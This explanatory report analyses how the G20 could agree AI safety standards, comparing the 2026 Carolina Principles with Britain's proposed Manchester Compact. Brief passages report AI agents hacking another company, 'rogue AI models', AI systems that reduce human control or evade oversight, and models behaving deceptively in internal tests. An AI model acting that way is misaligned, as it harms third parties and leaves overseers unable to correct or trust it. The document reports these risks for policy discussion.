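# AI safety standards through the G20: what a forum of major economies could agree and set up

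## What is a major-economies forum, and what is an AI safety standard?

The Group of 20, or G20, is a forum in which the governments of 19 large economies meet with the European Union and the African Union to coordinate economic policy and much else. An AI safety standard is an agreed statement of what an AI developer or a government must do, or of how to measure a risk, precise enough that an outsider could check whether it has been followed. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. In September 2026, G20 ministers endorsed a different text, the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American draft that favours existing rules over new ones.

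### How the G20 works

The 19 countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together with the two unions, they account for 85% of world GDP, 75% of international trade and two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The most obvious reason to discuss AI at the G20 is that its members include the United States and China, where most of the companies that train the most capable AI models have their headquarters.

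Finance ministers and central bank governors have met as the G20 since 1999. The leaders' summits began during the financial crisis of 2008, and the British government still cites them as proof that the forum can act. In *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, ministers credited the 2009 London summit with preventing a global depression. That is a host's view of its own summit, and economists would share the credit more widely.

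One member holds the presidency each year, setting the agenda, chairing the meetings and hosting the summit. The United States has the presidency for 2026 and is due to host the leaders near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain's summit follows in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. A president can greatly change what the forum works on. South Africa focused on climate change, debt and clean energy in 2025. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by July 2026 the United States had removed much of the agenda's substance and was treating the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

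Most of the work happens between summits. Each leader appoints a personal negotiator, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas oversee working groups of officials on subjects such as health, energy and the digital economy. Finance ministries and central banks run a parallel set of meetings. A text typically starts in a working group and then goes to the ministers responsible for the subject. If the presidency wants it to carry more weight, it then goes to the leaders, who may endorse it in the declaration that closes their summit. For example, ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina, and the American hosts planned to put them to the leaders in December for formal adoption, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The leaders' endorsement would give the principles more political weight but would not make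 them legally binding.

The G20 does not vote. It issues a text in its members' name when none of them blocks it, and no written rule defines what counts as blocking. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and opposed the language on climate. Envoys drew up the declaration without US input, the leaders present adopted it the next day, and a White House official called the process "shameful", according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. Argentina also stayed out but did not object to the others going ahead, according to Dawn's *South Africa terms G20 summit ‘win for multilateralism’* (2025). President Cyril Ramaphosa nonetheless claimed an overwhelming consensus. So members do have a veto, but its strength depends somewhat on how loosely the host defines consensus and whether the objector is in the room.

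When members cannot agree, the host can publish a chair's statement, which it writes alone and which commits nobody else. The foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta ended this way on 31 October 2026, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the presence of countries at war with one another. Weeks earlier, the same governments had unanimously backed the Carolina Principles, which suggests that governments deadlocked over wars can still agree on technology. However, a text that calls for few new rules is also easy to sign.

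The G20 has very little formal organisation. It has no founding treaty or charter, and so no agreed procedure for admitting members. When the United States invited Poland to Atlanta and proposed it for full membership, Russia's foreign minister complained that the invitation broke diplomatic rules, but the G20 had no written rule for him to cite. It has no permanent secretariat, so the host country's civil servants run its work for the year and then return to other jobs. It has no budget of its own, and the $1.1 trillion that leaders pledged in London in 2009 was to come from governments and from lenders such as the International Monetary Fund. It also has no legal powers. It cannot inspect a company or fine a state, and anything its leaders agree becomes law in a member country only if that country's legislature enacts it.

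The G7 is a smaller forum of seven advanced democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), with the European Union taking part. It too works by consensus without a charter. Its members produced the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, and leading AI companies agreed to report on it (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). The G7 reaches agreement more easily than the G20, but China, India and Brazil are not members.

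### Frontier AI and the risks that governments name

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government's 2023 wording, which Data Protection Report's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) reproduced, covers models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Because of the word "today's", the definition covers different models over time, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable now. This is convenient for a policy speech but awkward for a rule, because a company needs to know beforehand whether the rule applies to it. A standard for frontier AI therefore needs a measurable threshold, such as a test result or the computing power used in training, and somebody to revise the threshold as models improve.

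*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which UK government officials wrote while preparing the first AI safety summit in 2023, lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to manage. Misuse means that a person uses a working model to do harm, for instance in biological research, fraud, disinformation or cyberattacks. Of these, cyberattacks have gone most quickly from a predicted risk to a regular political issue. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months together. The Prime Minister's Office was a little more careful in *We need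 to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where officials inferred the use of AI tools from the speed and nature of the attack while investigations continued. Attributing attacks to AI is hard, and counts of "AI-assisted" attacks depend heavily on who makes them.

Loss of control is the more contested risk. According to Data Protection Report, the British discussion paper of 2023 described two routes to it: people hand control to systems whose aims differ from theirs, or the systems themselves actively reduce human control. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, said in a March 2026 answer that models may behave in unintended or unforeseen ways, and that many experts take seriously the possibility that this leads to loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, counted autonomous systems that evade human oversight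 among potential future threats, but said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", as quoted by the House of Lords Library.

AI that improves AI changed the tone in 2026. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. If models come to do nearly all of that work, with each generation building the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. Progress might then outrun the tests meant to catch dangerous abilities, and the people in charge might no longer understand what they are overseeing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Burnham in November that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. It added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be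 adequate for much more capable systems. This is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence the techniques will fail, but it is still an argument for standards, since somebody would have to produce the missing evidence.

### From a principle to a law

People use "standard" for anything from a sentence in a communiqué to a clause in a statute. For example, a demand that developers report serious incidents can be a vague statement, a binding law, or something in between.

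A safety standard starts as a principle, a general aim that does not specify what would count as meeting it. One of the four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept is that developers be open about the risks they know of and "quick to report incidents". Hardly anyone would object to this, but it would be hard to show that a developer had broken it, because "quick" could mean within an hour or within three months, and an "incident" could be a model helping a terrorist or deleting the wrong folder. The principle also does not specify who should receive the reports. A call that Emmanuel Macron organised from Paris on 9 November 2026 was similarly general. Governments and seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed better incident reporting, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency gave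 no timetable and no sanctions.

Soft law is the lawyers' term for commitments that states make publicly but are not legally bound to keep. Almost everything the G20 produces is soft law. *The G20 and Global AI Governance* (Radu, 2024) places declarations and guidelines at one end of a spectrum and binding instruments such as treaties at the other. Soft law is quicker to negotiate and easier to adapt, and companies and technical bodies can take part. But states can easily fail to act on it. All 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but by Radu's account fewer than a quarter had put the proposed policy tools into effect by mid-2024.

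The next step is technical practice, which means describing what competent organisations do in enough detail for others to copy. This requires a more precise term than "report". NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. (NIST is the American standards and measurement agency.) The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by leading developers, argued in a paper the same month that voluntary channels are generally better for lower-risk incidents and near misses, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Developers have an obvious interest in narrow triggers,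 but the argument has some merit, because if a company must notify the state of every odd result, its lawyers will advise engineers to record fewer of them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is working at this level too. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

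A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body adopts through a set procedure, usually with a vote. For incident reporting, a standard would have to define an incident, grade its severity, set a reporting deadline and list what the report must contain, so that two companies would report the same event in comparable ways. In the neighbouring field of AI security, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) first issued its requirements for AI systems as a technical specification. After national standards bodies voted, it published them in January 2026 as a full European Standard, with 13 principles and requirements across five phases from design to end of life, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). The vote gave the text wider standing, but a company could still ignore it without breaking any law.

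Only a legislature, or a public authority with delegated powers, can make reporting compulsory. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed at the end of November 2026, would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. That duty would fall on the victims of an attack, not on the developer of any AI tool the attacker used. The European Union's AI Act does require developers to report serious incidents without undue delay if their general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a mandatory national-security regime because it considers frontier AI development one of the sectors that pose extreme risks, along with civilian nuclear power and aviation. However, its scheme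 starts after deployment, and AISI now sees risks emerging while a model is still in development.

The order can vary. A legislature can impose a broad duty first and leave the details to later guidance, or it can base its rules on an existing standard, as Australia did when it used an older ETSI text for its compulsory smart-device security rules, in effect from March 2026. The second route matters for the G20, which has no legal powers. It can adopt a principle itself and ask a technical body to write the practice or the standard. Its members can then choose to write the result into their own laws.

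### Standards for products, for developers and for states

Standards also differ in whom or what they govern. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. ETSI's standard, for example, covers AI systems intended for real-world deployment. A product standard might also require a model to keep records detailed enough that, after an incident, investigators could reconstruct what it did.

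A management standard governs how a company runs itself, including who may approve a release, who can halt a training run, and how staff raise an alarm. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is one for organisations that develop or use AI. For incidents, a management standard would require a named person with the authority to decide within hours whether an event must be reported to the government. This is the kind of standard most relevant to self-improving AI. Much of the risk from such AI would arise inside a company, in models that help with research and are never sold, so a standard that applies only once a product is on the market would come too late.

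States also need standards, because a developer's prompt report can achieve nothing if no office exists to receive it, if the office lacks staff who can understand it, or if the office doesn't pass on a warning that other countries need. A standard for states might commit each government to designate an authority, staff it and send serious warnings abroad within a fixed time. Governments can make these commitments on their own behalf, so standards for states are the closest to what the G20 already does.

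### What it means to institutionalise a standard

Institutionalising a standard means giving it fixed tasks, staff, procedures and reviews that continue when the presidency changes. Radu describes a similar idea, "institutional solidification", which sits between soft law and binding law. It refers to efforts to make a procedure, a working group or a concern more permanent, often through a dedicated secretariat or just a paid staff member.

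Whether an agreement comes with paid staff is a better test of it than how grandly it is announced. Suppose the leaders in Manchester agree that developers should report serious incidents. If this is only a paragraph in a declaration, whoever holds the presidency in 2028 may repeat, weaken or forget it without having to explain why. A new working group would do somewhat better, but only for as long as later presidencies keep convening it. An institutional version would have an office that receives reports from governments on a common form, staff whose contracts outlast the British presidency, and a date by which members must review how each of them has done. None of this requires a treaty. The G20's leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, at their London summit in 2009, and it began work without one.

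## What has the G20 agreed on AI, and what is proposed for 2027?

Since 2019 the G20 has agreed several non-binding texts on AI, none of them precise enough for an outsider to check whether a developer has complied. Britain wants the leaders to go further in November 2027. It will have to start from the Carolina Principles, which it and the other members endorsed in September 2026. In those principles, ministers favoured using existing rules wherever they are adequate.

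### The AI Principles of 2019

The G20 reached its first agreement devoted to AI in June 2019, during Japan's presidency. Ministers responsible for trade and the digital economy adopted the G20 AI Principles, and the leaders welcomed them at their Osaka summit later that month. The ministers took the wording from a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a few weeks earlier. China, India and Russia do not belong to the OECD, so the G20 mainly added the backing of more governments.

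The five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human values and fairness, be transparent, be safe and secure, and have someone accountable for how it works. Under the safety principle, an AI system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without posing an unreasonable safety risk. Ministers did not define "unreasonable", choose a test or give anyone the job of checking. They supported the principles but only "took note" of the accompanying recommendations to governments, which include cooperation on technical standards. In diplomatic language, taking note of a text means little more than acknowledging it.

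G20 ministers acknowledged the principles by name, along with the group's other work on AI, in their innovation ministerial statement of 2 September 2026. A G20 text can therefore remain a reference through several changes of presidency, although this one has probably lasted partly because keeping it requires so little of governments.

### What nine years of communiqués can show

The most systematic study of the G20's record on AI comes from AIxGEO, a research project whose work Cambridge's Bennett School publishes. The project analysed 71 official G20 documents covering the nine presidencies from China's in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024 (Turobov, 2025, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*).

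The researchers found in the documents that successive G20 presidencies took a cooperative approach to AI and developed it sector by sector. This contrasts with the popular picture of AI as a race between Washington and Beijing that only one of them can win. Turobov thinks this approach deliberately insulated AI governance from great-power rivalry, but he concedes that the G20 left the broader structures of economic power largely unexamined.

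The continuity is somewhat surprising, given how much the hosts' politics differed, but communiqués are poor evidence about rivalry between members. A G20 text contains only what no member blocked, so its language would be cooperative even if the members distrusted each other completely. During the same years, the United States barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, and nobody could learn that from a declaration that both governments had to approve.

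The wording also can't show what governments did afterwards. For example, the digital economy ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, in September 2024 and, in the G20's 2024 declaration, reaffirmed the importance of "building safety, resilience, security and trust" in the digital economy. A government that signed this could pass a strict AI law or none at all and be equally faithful to it. To find out whether the G20 changed anything, a researcher would need to compare national laws and budgets before and after each text, and separate the G20's influence from other pressures on governments to act on AI.

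### Johannesburg without the United States

The ministers at Maceió had discussed AI mainly as a way to support sustainable development and reduce inequality, and South Africa kept to that approach in 2025. The leaders adopted the Johannesburg declaration on 22 November 2025. PTI's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability key pillars of inclusive growth, says G20 Declaration* described this as a consensus of the leaders who attended, a group that did not include the United States.

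Some commentators thought the absence would cost Washington influence over AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that American companies build the best models, but that this lead is fragile without influence over norms. It says the United States could end up following rules set by others if other countries agree on a vision of AI based on development, inclusion and human rights. It also says there is some truth in the view that Johannesburg was a win for China, which has long argued that developing countries deserve a larger voice.

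Events over the next ten months did not support the Atlantic Council's argument. The United States took over the presidency, drafted its own text and got China to agree to it. The argument may still hold over a longer period, but a new G20 host writes the first draft every year, and missing one summit did not stop the United States from using its turn. Britain should expect later hosts to write their own texts too, whatever it achieves in Manchester.

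### What ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The American text came out of a meeting of ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, presented the Carolina Principles on the first day and told reporters that China had signed them, but he did not provide a copy, as Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters. Journalists therefore first relied on officials' descriptions of the principles, and some coverage does not match the text the ministers published.

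The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) set out 24 aims in three groups, on research, commercialisation and adoption. Neither the term "artificial intelligence" nor the word "safety" appears in them. Ministers wrote about emerging technologies in general, and most of the aims concern matters such as research funding, faster permits and government procurement. Almost all the passages that matter for AI standards are in the group on adoption.

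Ministers there aim to apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate". For instance, a medicines regulator would oversee AI that helps design drugs, and a financial regulator would oversee AI that approves loans. The reasoning is that these regulators already know their fields and have enforcement powers. Any new regulation should deal with "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and should fill gaps without duplicating protections. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, summarised this as relying on existing sector rules "rather than creating new requirements". That slightly overstates the text, because ministers allowed for new requirements where a government can point to a gap.

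Two further aims could favour either side in an argument about safety. The first is that governments should update their rules when new capabilities or evidence show that the rules no longer suit the technologies in use. A government could cite this to loosen a rule or to tighten one. The second is that governments should consider the opportunity cost of delayed adoption, meaning the benefits people lose while they wait for a product. This is fair to count, because a slow approval process for a good diagnostic tool harms the patients who would have used it. But the ministers did not include a matching aim on the harm from adopting a product too early.

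Ministers support technical standards that are "performance-based and outcome-oriented", including international standards from the recognised standards bodies. A performance-based standard sets the required result and leaves the method to the company. For a frontier model, it might limit how often the model gives working help with a cyberattack in a specified test. The AISI could propose such standards without contradicting the Carolina Principles.

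The ministers also issued a longer statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six subjects, including "AI for standards and standards for AI". Under that heading, ministers treated standards mainly as a matter of trade, and said that standards should give investors certainty and avoid unnecessary obstacles to commerce. The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a sentence on using AI to compare test data. Ministers also affirmed that consumers will determine through free market competition which AI models best meet their needs. The most useful phrase for Britain is probably the encouragement to "advance measurement science for AI", because nobody can write a checkable safety standard without agreed ways of measuring what a model can do.

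### How much the consensus was worth

Everyone endorsed the texts, though some were less pleased with them than others. Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said afterward that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. She added that it was not easy for so many countries to agree on such a topic, according to Business Standard. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, asked the officials in a video address to set up safety tests for AI systems. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised them to regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm.

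Little of this unease appears in the published texts, which contain no plan for safety tests and no mention of rogue models. Phrases such as "human-centric", "fundamental freedoms" and "protecting our peoples from risks" may have come from members who wanted more, though the texts do not show who asked for them.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that all 20 countries had agreed and that it had taken an enormous amount of work, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). In the same week, China accepted only parts of a separate statement by the G20's finance ministers because it objected to wording on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported. China was therefore willing to withhold its consent when wording affected its interests, so its consent to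 the Carolina Principles suggests that it saw little in them that would constrain it. Getting its consent to a British text that required developers to open themselves to inspection would be much harder.

The leaders have not adopted the principles, because in early December the Miami summit was still to come.

### Do the principles rule out a new AI body?

Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, thought this strategy effective because the United States did not need to win an argument about what the rules should say if nobody had the job of writing them. After the meeting, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard described the principles as a call to avoid creating new AI regulatory bodies.

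Neither the published principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a call or mentions new regulatory bodies, national or international. Other members may have had the wording removed, or American officials may have been describing their own aims, which reporters mistook for the contents of the texts. A government that sets up an AI regulator does not break the Carolina Principles. It would have to explain why existing regulators could not do the job, since ministers preferred to use those regulators' expertise, but the requirement to identify a gap applies to new rules, not new bodies.

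An international body is harder to judge. In both texts, ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, but also leave room for members to take part in "international discussions". A body that could bind governments or license models would clearly conflict with that, while one that compared test methods, published findings or reviewed consenting members would conflict much less. Ministers elsewhere promise to promote voluntary international cooperation and the sharing of best practice. Still, the phrase "international discussions" is a weak basis for a permanent staff, and a hostile government could argue that ministers meant only talks.

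So the wording discourages an international regulator with binding powers but leaves room for an advisory or technical body. Governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home, as Stan pointed out, and the Carolina Principles contain no sentence that opponents of such a body could quote against it. The American government's stated opposition is a bigger obstacle than anything in the text, because the G20 works by consensus.

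### From Chapel Hill to the United Nations

Safety came up again within weeks, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened G20 ministers on 18 September to discuss it, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By then, an AI researcher's warning that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade had caused wide alarm, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. OpenAI had also disclosed over the summer that its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Solomon said that worries about frontier models getting out of control were real but not new, and that what had changed was the speed.

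In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world and promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency. King Charles had hosted a meeting on AI the week before. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to settle principles that each country then put into effect. He wanted governments to agree global principles and standards that would give them the transparency and access they need to prepare for AI's risks. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* (2026) reported that he promised a single set of global principles and standards.

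In the same speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend critical infrastructure. Britain was asking for worldwide standards while working closely with the government most reluctant to have them. The partnership could make Washington more willing to listen to Burnham, but it could also make Beijing doubt Britain's impartiality as a mediator.

Liz Kendall, technology secretary until summer 2026, told Politico that ministers had discussed making AI central to the presidency before Burnham's government took office that July. Politico's early December analysis also quoted an unnamed official who thought Burnham had not cared about AI at all when he became prime minister. His allies disputed this.

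### The AISI letter and the four guardrails

Burnham gave the fullest account of the proposal on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He relied on a letter the AISI had written the day before, which he had asked it to publish that afternoon. Besides the warning described earlier, that AI could outrun human control, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported.

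According to enikos.gr, a source told Politico that Burnham asked the AISI for its gravest concerns after the cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, so that the letter would coincide with his appearance before the committee. Nothing suggests that the AISI exaggerated, and it stated its uncertainty plainly. But a letter written to meet that request is not a balanced assessment, which would also cover the evidence that control is improving and say how likely each outcome is. The letter supports the case for preparing but does not settle how much governments should give up to do so.

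Burnham then asked for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

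The first guardrail is the most ambitious and the furthest from being a standard. By the AISI's own account, nobody has reliable evidence that they can guarantee the result it describes for much more capable systems. A developer could not honestly certify that it had met this guardrail, and an inspector could not confirm it. Negotiators would have to replace it with things people can observe, such as whether staff can halt a training run, or how often monitoring catches a model that a tester has instructed to misbehave.

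The third guardrail is closer to workable, because outside experts, including the AISI, already test models by agreement with some developers. The hard questions concern access, since an expert who sees only the finished product through its public interface will learn far less than one who can examine a model during training. Burnham's wording would allow either. He also did not say who would choose the experts or what would happen if they found a developer's precautions inadequate.

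The fourth mixes two unrelated matters, a safety aim and an industrial policy. A standard could cover keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but no developer could meaningfully violate a commitment to build AI for science and medicine. Politico thought Burnham included the benefits to avoid dwelling only on catastrophe. This may be good diplomacy, because countries without frontier developers have more reason to sign an agreement that promises them something.

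None of the four deals with the pace of development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed measures to manage that pace in a November essay, along with risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The omission is noticeable because Burnham spoke to Amodei two days before the hearing and warned MPs about AI that improves itself. It would be much harder to get the United States or China to agree to slow down than to report incidents. But if AI capabilities are about to exceed our ability to control them, openness and inspection would help only if somebody were prepared to stop or delay a project because of what the inspectors found.

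To support the plan, Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the AISI's expertise to other countries. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It promised that, before the Miami meeting, the AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion. Those details matter because the guardrails alone give negotiators very little to negotiate over.

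### Two stages, and a date that may be too late

Few people know what form the compact will take, according to enikos.gr's account of a Politico report. Some in the British government expect two stages. The first would be technical standards for developing advanced AI. Many of these are already being discussed or developed, and companies could largely police their own compliance. The second stage, if it happens at all, would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

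There is a good case for this order because companies can adopt a shared test without waiting for a treaty, and governments find it easier to endorse a practice that already works. The order also fits the AISI's stated preference for helping developers establish good practice over mandating requirements. But the first stage relies on the companies whose conduct is in question. Burnham's third guardrail calls for independent checks, which a standard that companies police themselves doesn't provide. If the second stage never happened, Britain would have a compact that didn't meet its own guardrails.

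Critics have attacked both the content and the date. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, told a conference that the four principles needed a lot of work. An unnamed Labour MP called Britain's approach a mess and claimed that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. According to another of Politico's sources, Burnham and his team were still working on the principles over the weekend before the Monday hearing. Anonymous complaints from a politician's own party deserve some scepticism, but the charge of vagueness is fair because it is hard to tell what would breach the first guardrail.

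Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. He wants the work to start at once, but the G20's calendar makes that harder. The Miami summit was expected to focus mainly on the war in Ukraine and have no separate session on technology, so British officials planned to raise the four ideas in private conversations there. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that the first sherpa meetings, in December or January and then in March, tend to shape what the host will try to get agreed at the summit.

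The date may also be too early for finished standards. Andrew Strait, who led the AISI's work on societal resilience until August 2026, said that fully formed ones would take years to develop. The summit could therefore come before the technical work is complete but after the danger Burnham describes has arrived. Burnham could reduce the risk of acting too late by following the American example, in which ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles more than three months before the leaders were due to see them. British ministers could seek agreement on incident reporting or common tests in the spring or summer of 2027 and leave the harder questions for the Manchester summit.

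### How the two texts compare

The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, so the Carolina Principles, a finished ministerial text, can only be compared with what Britain has asked for so far.

| Point | Carolina Principles, September 2026 | British proposal, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging technologies in general | Frontier AI |
| Main aim | Faster innovation and adoption | Human control over AI, for public benefit |
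| New rules | Only where existing law leaves a gap | Global principles and standards, which each country would put into effect |
| Technical standards | Performance-based, including international ones from standards bodies | AISI to publish proposals for discussion |
| Testing | Trials in supervised or real-world settings, mainly to speed up adoption | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
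| Incident reports | No provision | Developers report quickly |
| International cooperation | Voluntary, with national sovereignty preserved | A compact among the leaders, in a form still undecided |
| New international body | No mention | No mention in the four guardrails |
| Status | Ministers have endorsed it; leaders have yet to adopt it | No agreed text |

On paper, the compact and the G20 texts are more compatible than the politics around them. Britain accepted the Chapel Hill texts and published the G20's 2026 ministerial statement on its own website on 4 September, less than three weeks before Burnham's UN speech. It can argue that the compact fills the kind of gap for which ministers allowed new rules. Sector regulators oversee the use of a technology in medicine, banking or transport. When a developer uses its models to build the next generation of models in its own laboratories,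 no patient, borrower or passenger is involved, and no sector regulator has an obvious claim to oversee the work. The prospect of AI improving itself without human direction also seems a clear example of a "novel consideration".

The US government's counterargument is that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", as Kratsios told the delegates in Chapel Hill. Many past technologies looked unprecedented to the people who feared them, and existing law could often deal with them. The ministers also tied rule updates to evidence about "deployed technologies", but the risks that most worry the AISI may appear before deployment. A government opposed to the compact could say that there is not yet evidence of a gap in existing rules. Britain would reply that by the time deployed systems provide that evidence, they could already cause harm.

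The deepest disagreement is about who has to prove what. Suppose a developer has trained a very capable model but cannot show that people could tell when it was going wrong. Under Burnham's first guardrail, this alone would be a reason to hold the model back. Under the Carolina Principles, a government should also count the benefits the public would lose through the delay, and might reasonably conclude that a known benefit outweighs an unproven danger. Both approaches are defensible for an ordinary product. The case for Burnham's gets stronger as the possible harm becomes larger and less reversible, because a government can approve a delayed medicine next year but may not be able to undo a loss of control over AI.

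The texts also differ on who should judge a model. The ministers' confidence in consumers makes sense for usefulness, since people quickly notice if a model writes bad code. But consumers cannot know whether a model behaved deceptively in the developer's internal tests, and many of the people at risk are not customers. For example, people who depend on Britain's work and pensions ministry did not choose whatever AI tools its attackers used. Burnham's guardrail on independent experts therefore adds a check that competition among developers cannot provide.

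Countries do not all need to pass the same law to deal with these differences. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) points out that the European Union relies on legal compliance to reduce bias in AI systems, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations uses voluntary standards and notices to users. It concludes that the effect of rules matters more than their form, and that different systems can work together without a single model of regulation. This is encouraging for a G20 compact, but a voluntary standard and a law can have very different effects on a company that doesn't want to cooperate, even if they can have the same effect on one that does.

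The approach Burnham described at the United Nations is probably the most consistent with what Britain has already signed. The G20 would agree the standards, and each country would put them into effect through its own law. This would respect the sovereignty clause and would not need a treaty, but it would also let each government decide how seriously to take the standards.

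## When does a shared standard change what states want to do?

A government will take a standard seriously if keeping it leaves the country better off than breaking it, given what the government expects others to do. In some areas of AI safety, agreeing on a common rule is enough to make that true. In others, a government could gain by signing and then quietly doing less than it promised, so an agreement works only if it also changes governments' incentives, for instance by closing a valuable market to countries that don't comply.

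### Agreeing on a rule and keeping it

Political scientists call the easier case a coordination problem. Everyone gains if all follow the same rule, and once they do, nobody has a reason to depart from it. For example, two neighbouring countries that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out, so both want to divide up the frequencies and stick to the division, though they may still quarrel over who gets which. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argued that disputes over global communications were mostly about which workable arrangement to choose, and that the outcomes depended on governments' interests and relative power.

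In a cooperation problem, each government gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected that scholars were using this game to model every collective problem, although coordination problems have very different properties. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, criticised the habit of classifying each problem as one type or the other. His criticism is fair, because governments often face both problems in turn. They bargain over whose test to use, and then each decides whether to run it honestly.

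AI safety has many coordination problems. Governments could all use the same incident report form, severity scale and method for measuring the computing power used to train a model. Each would prefer the version its own companies already use, but almost any common version is better than twenty different ones. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models behave in game-theory scenarios, also classes standard-setting as a coordination problem and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas.

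The burdensome parts of safety are cooperation problems. A state that makes its developers spend months on tests, guard their models against theft or halt a promising training run bears the burden itself, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Incident reporting is partly a coordination problem, because states have to agree on a form, and partly a cooperation problem, because a government that fills it in honestly may embarrass a leading domestic company and give rivals useful information.

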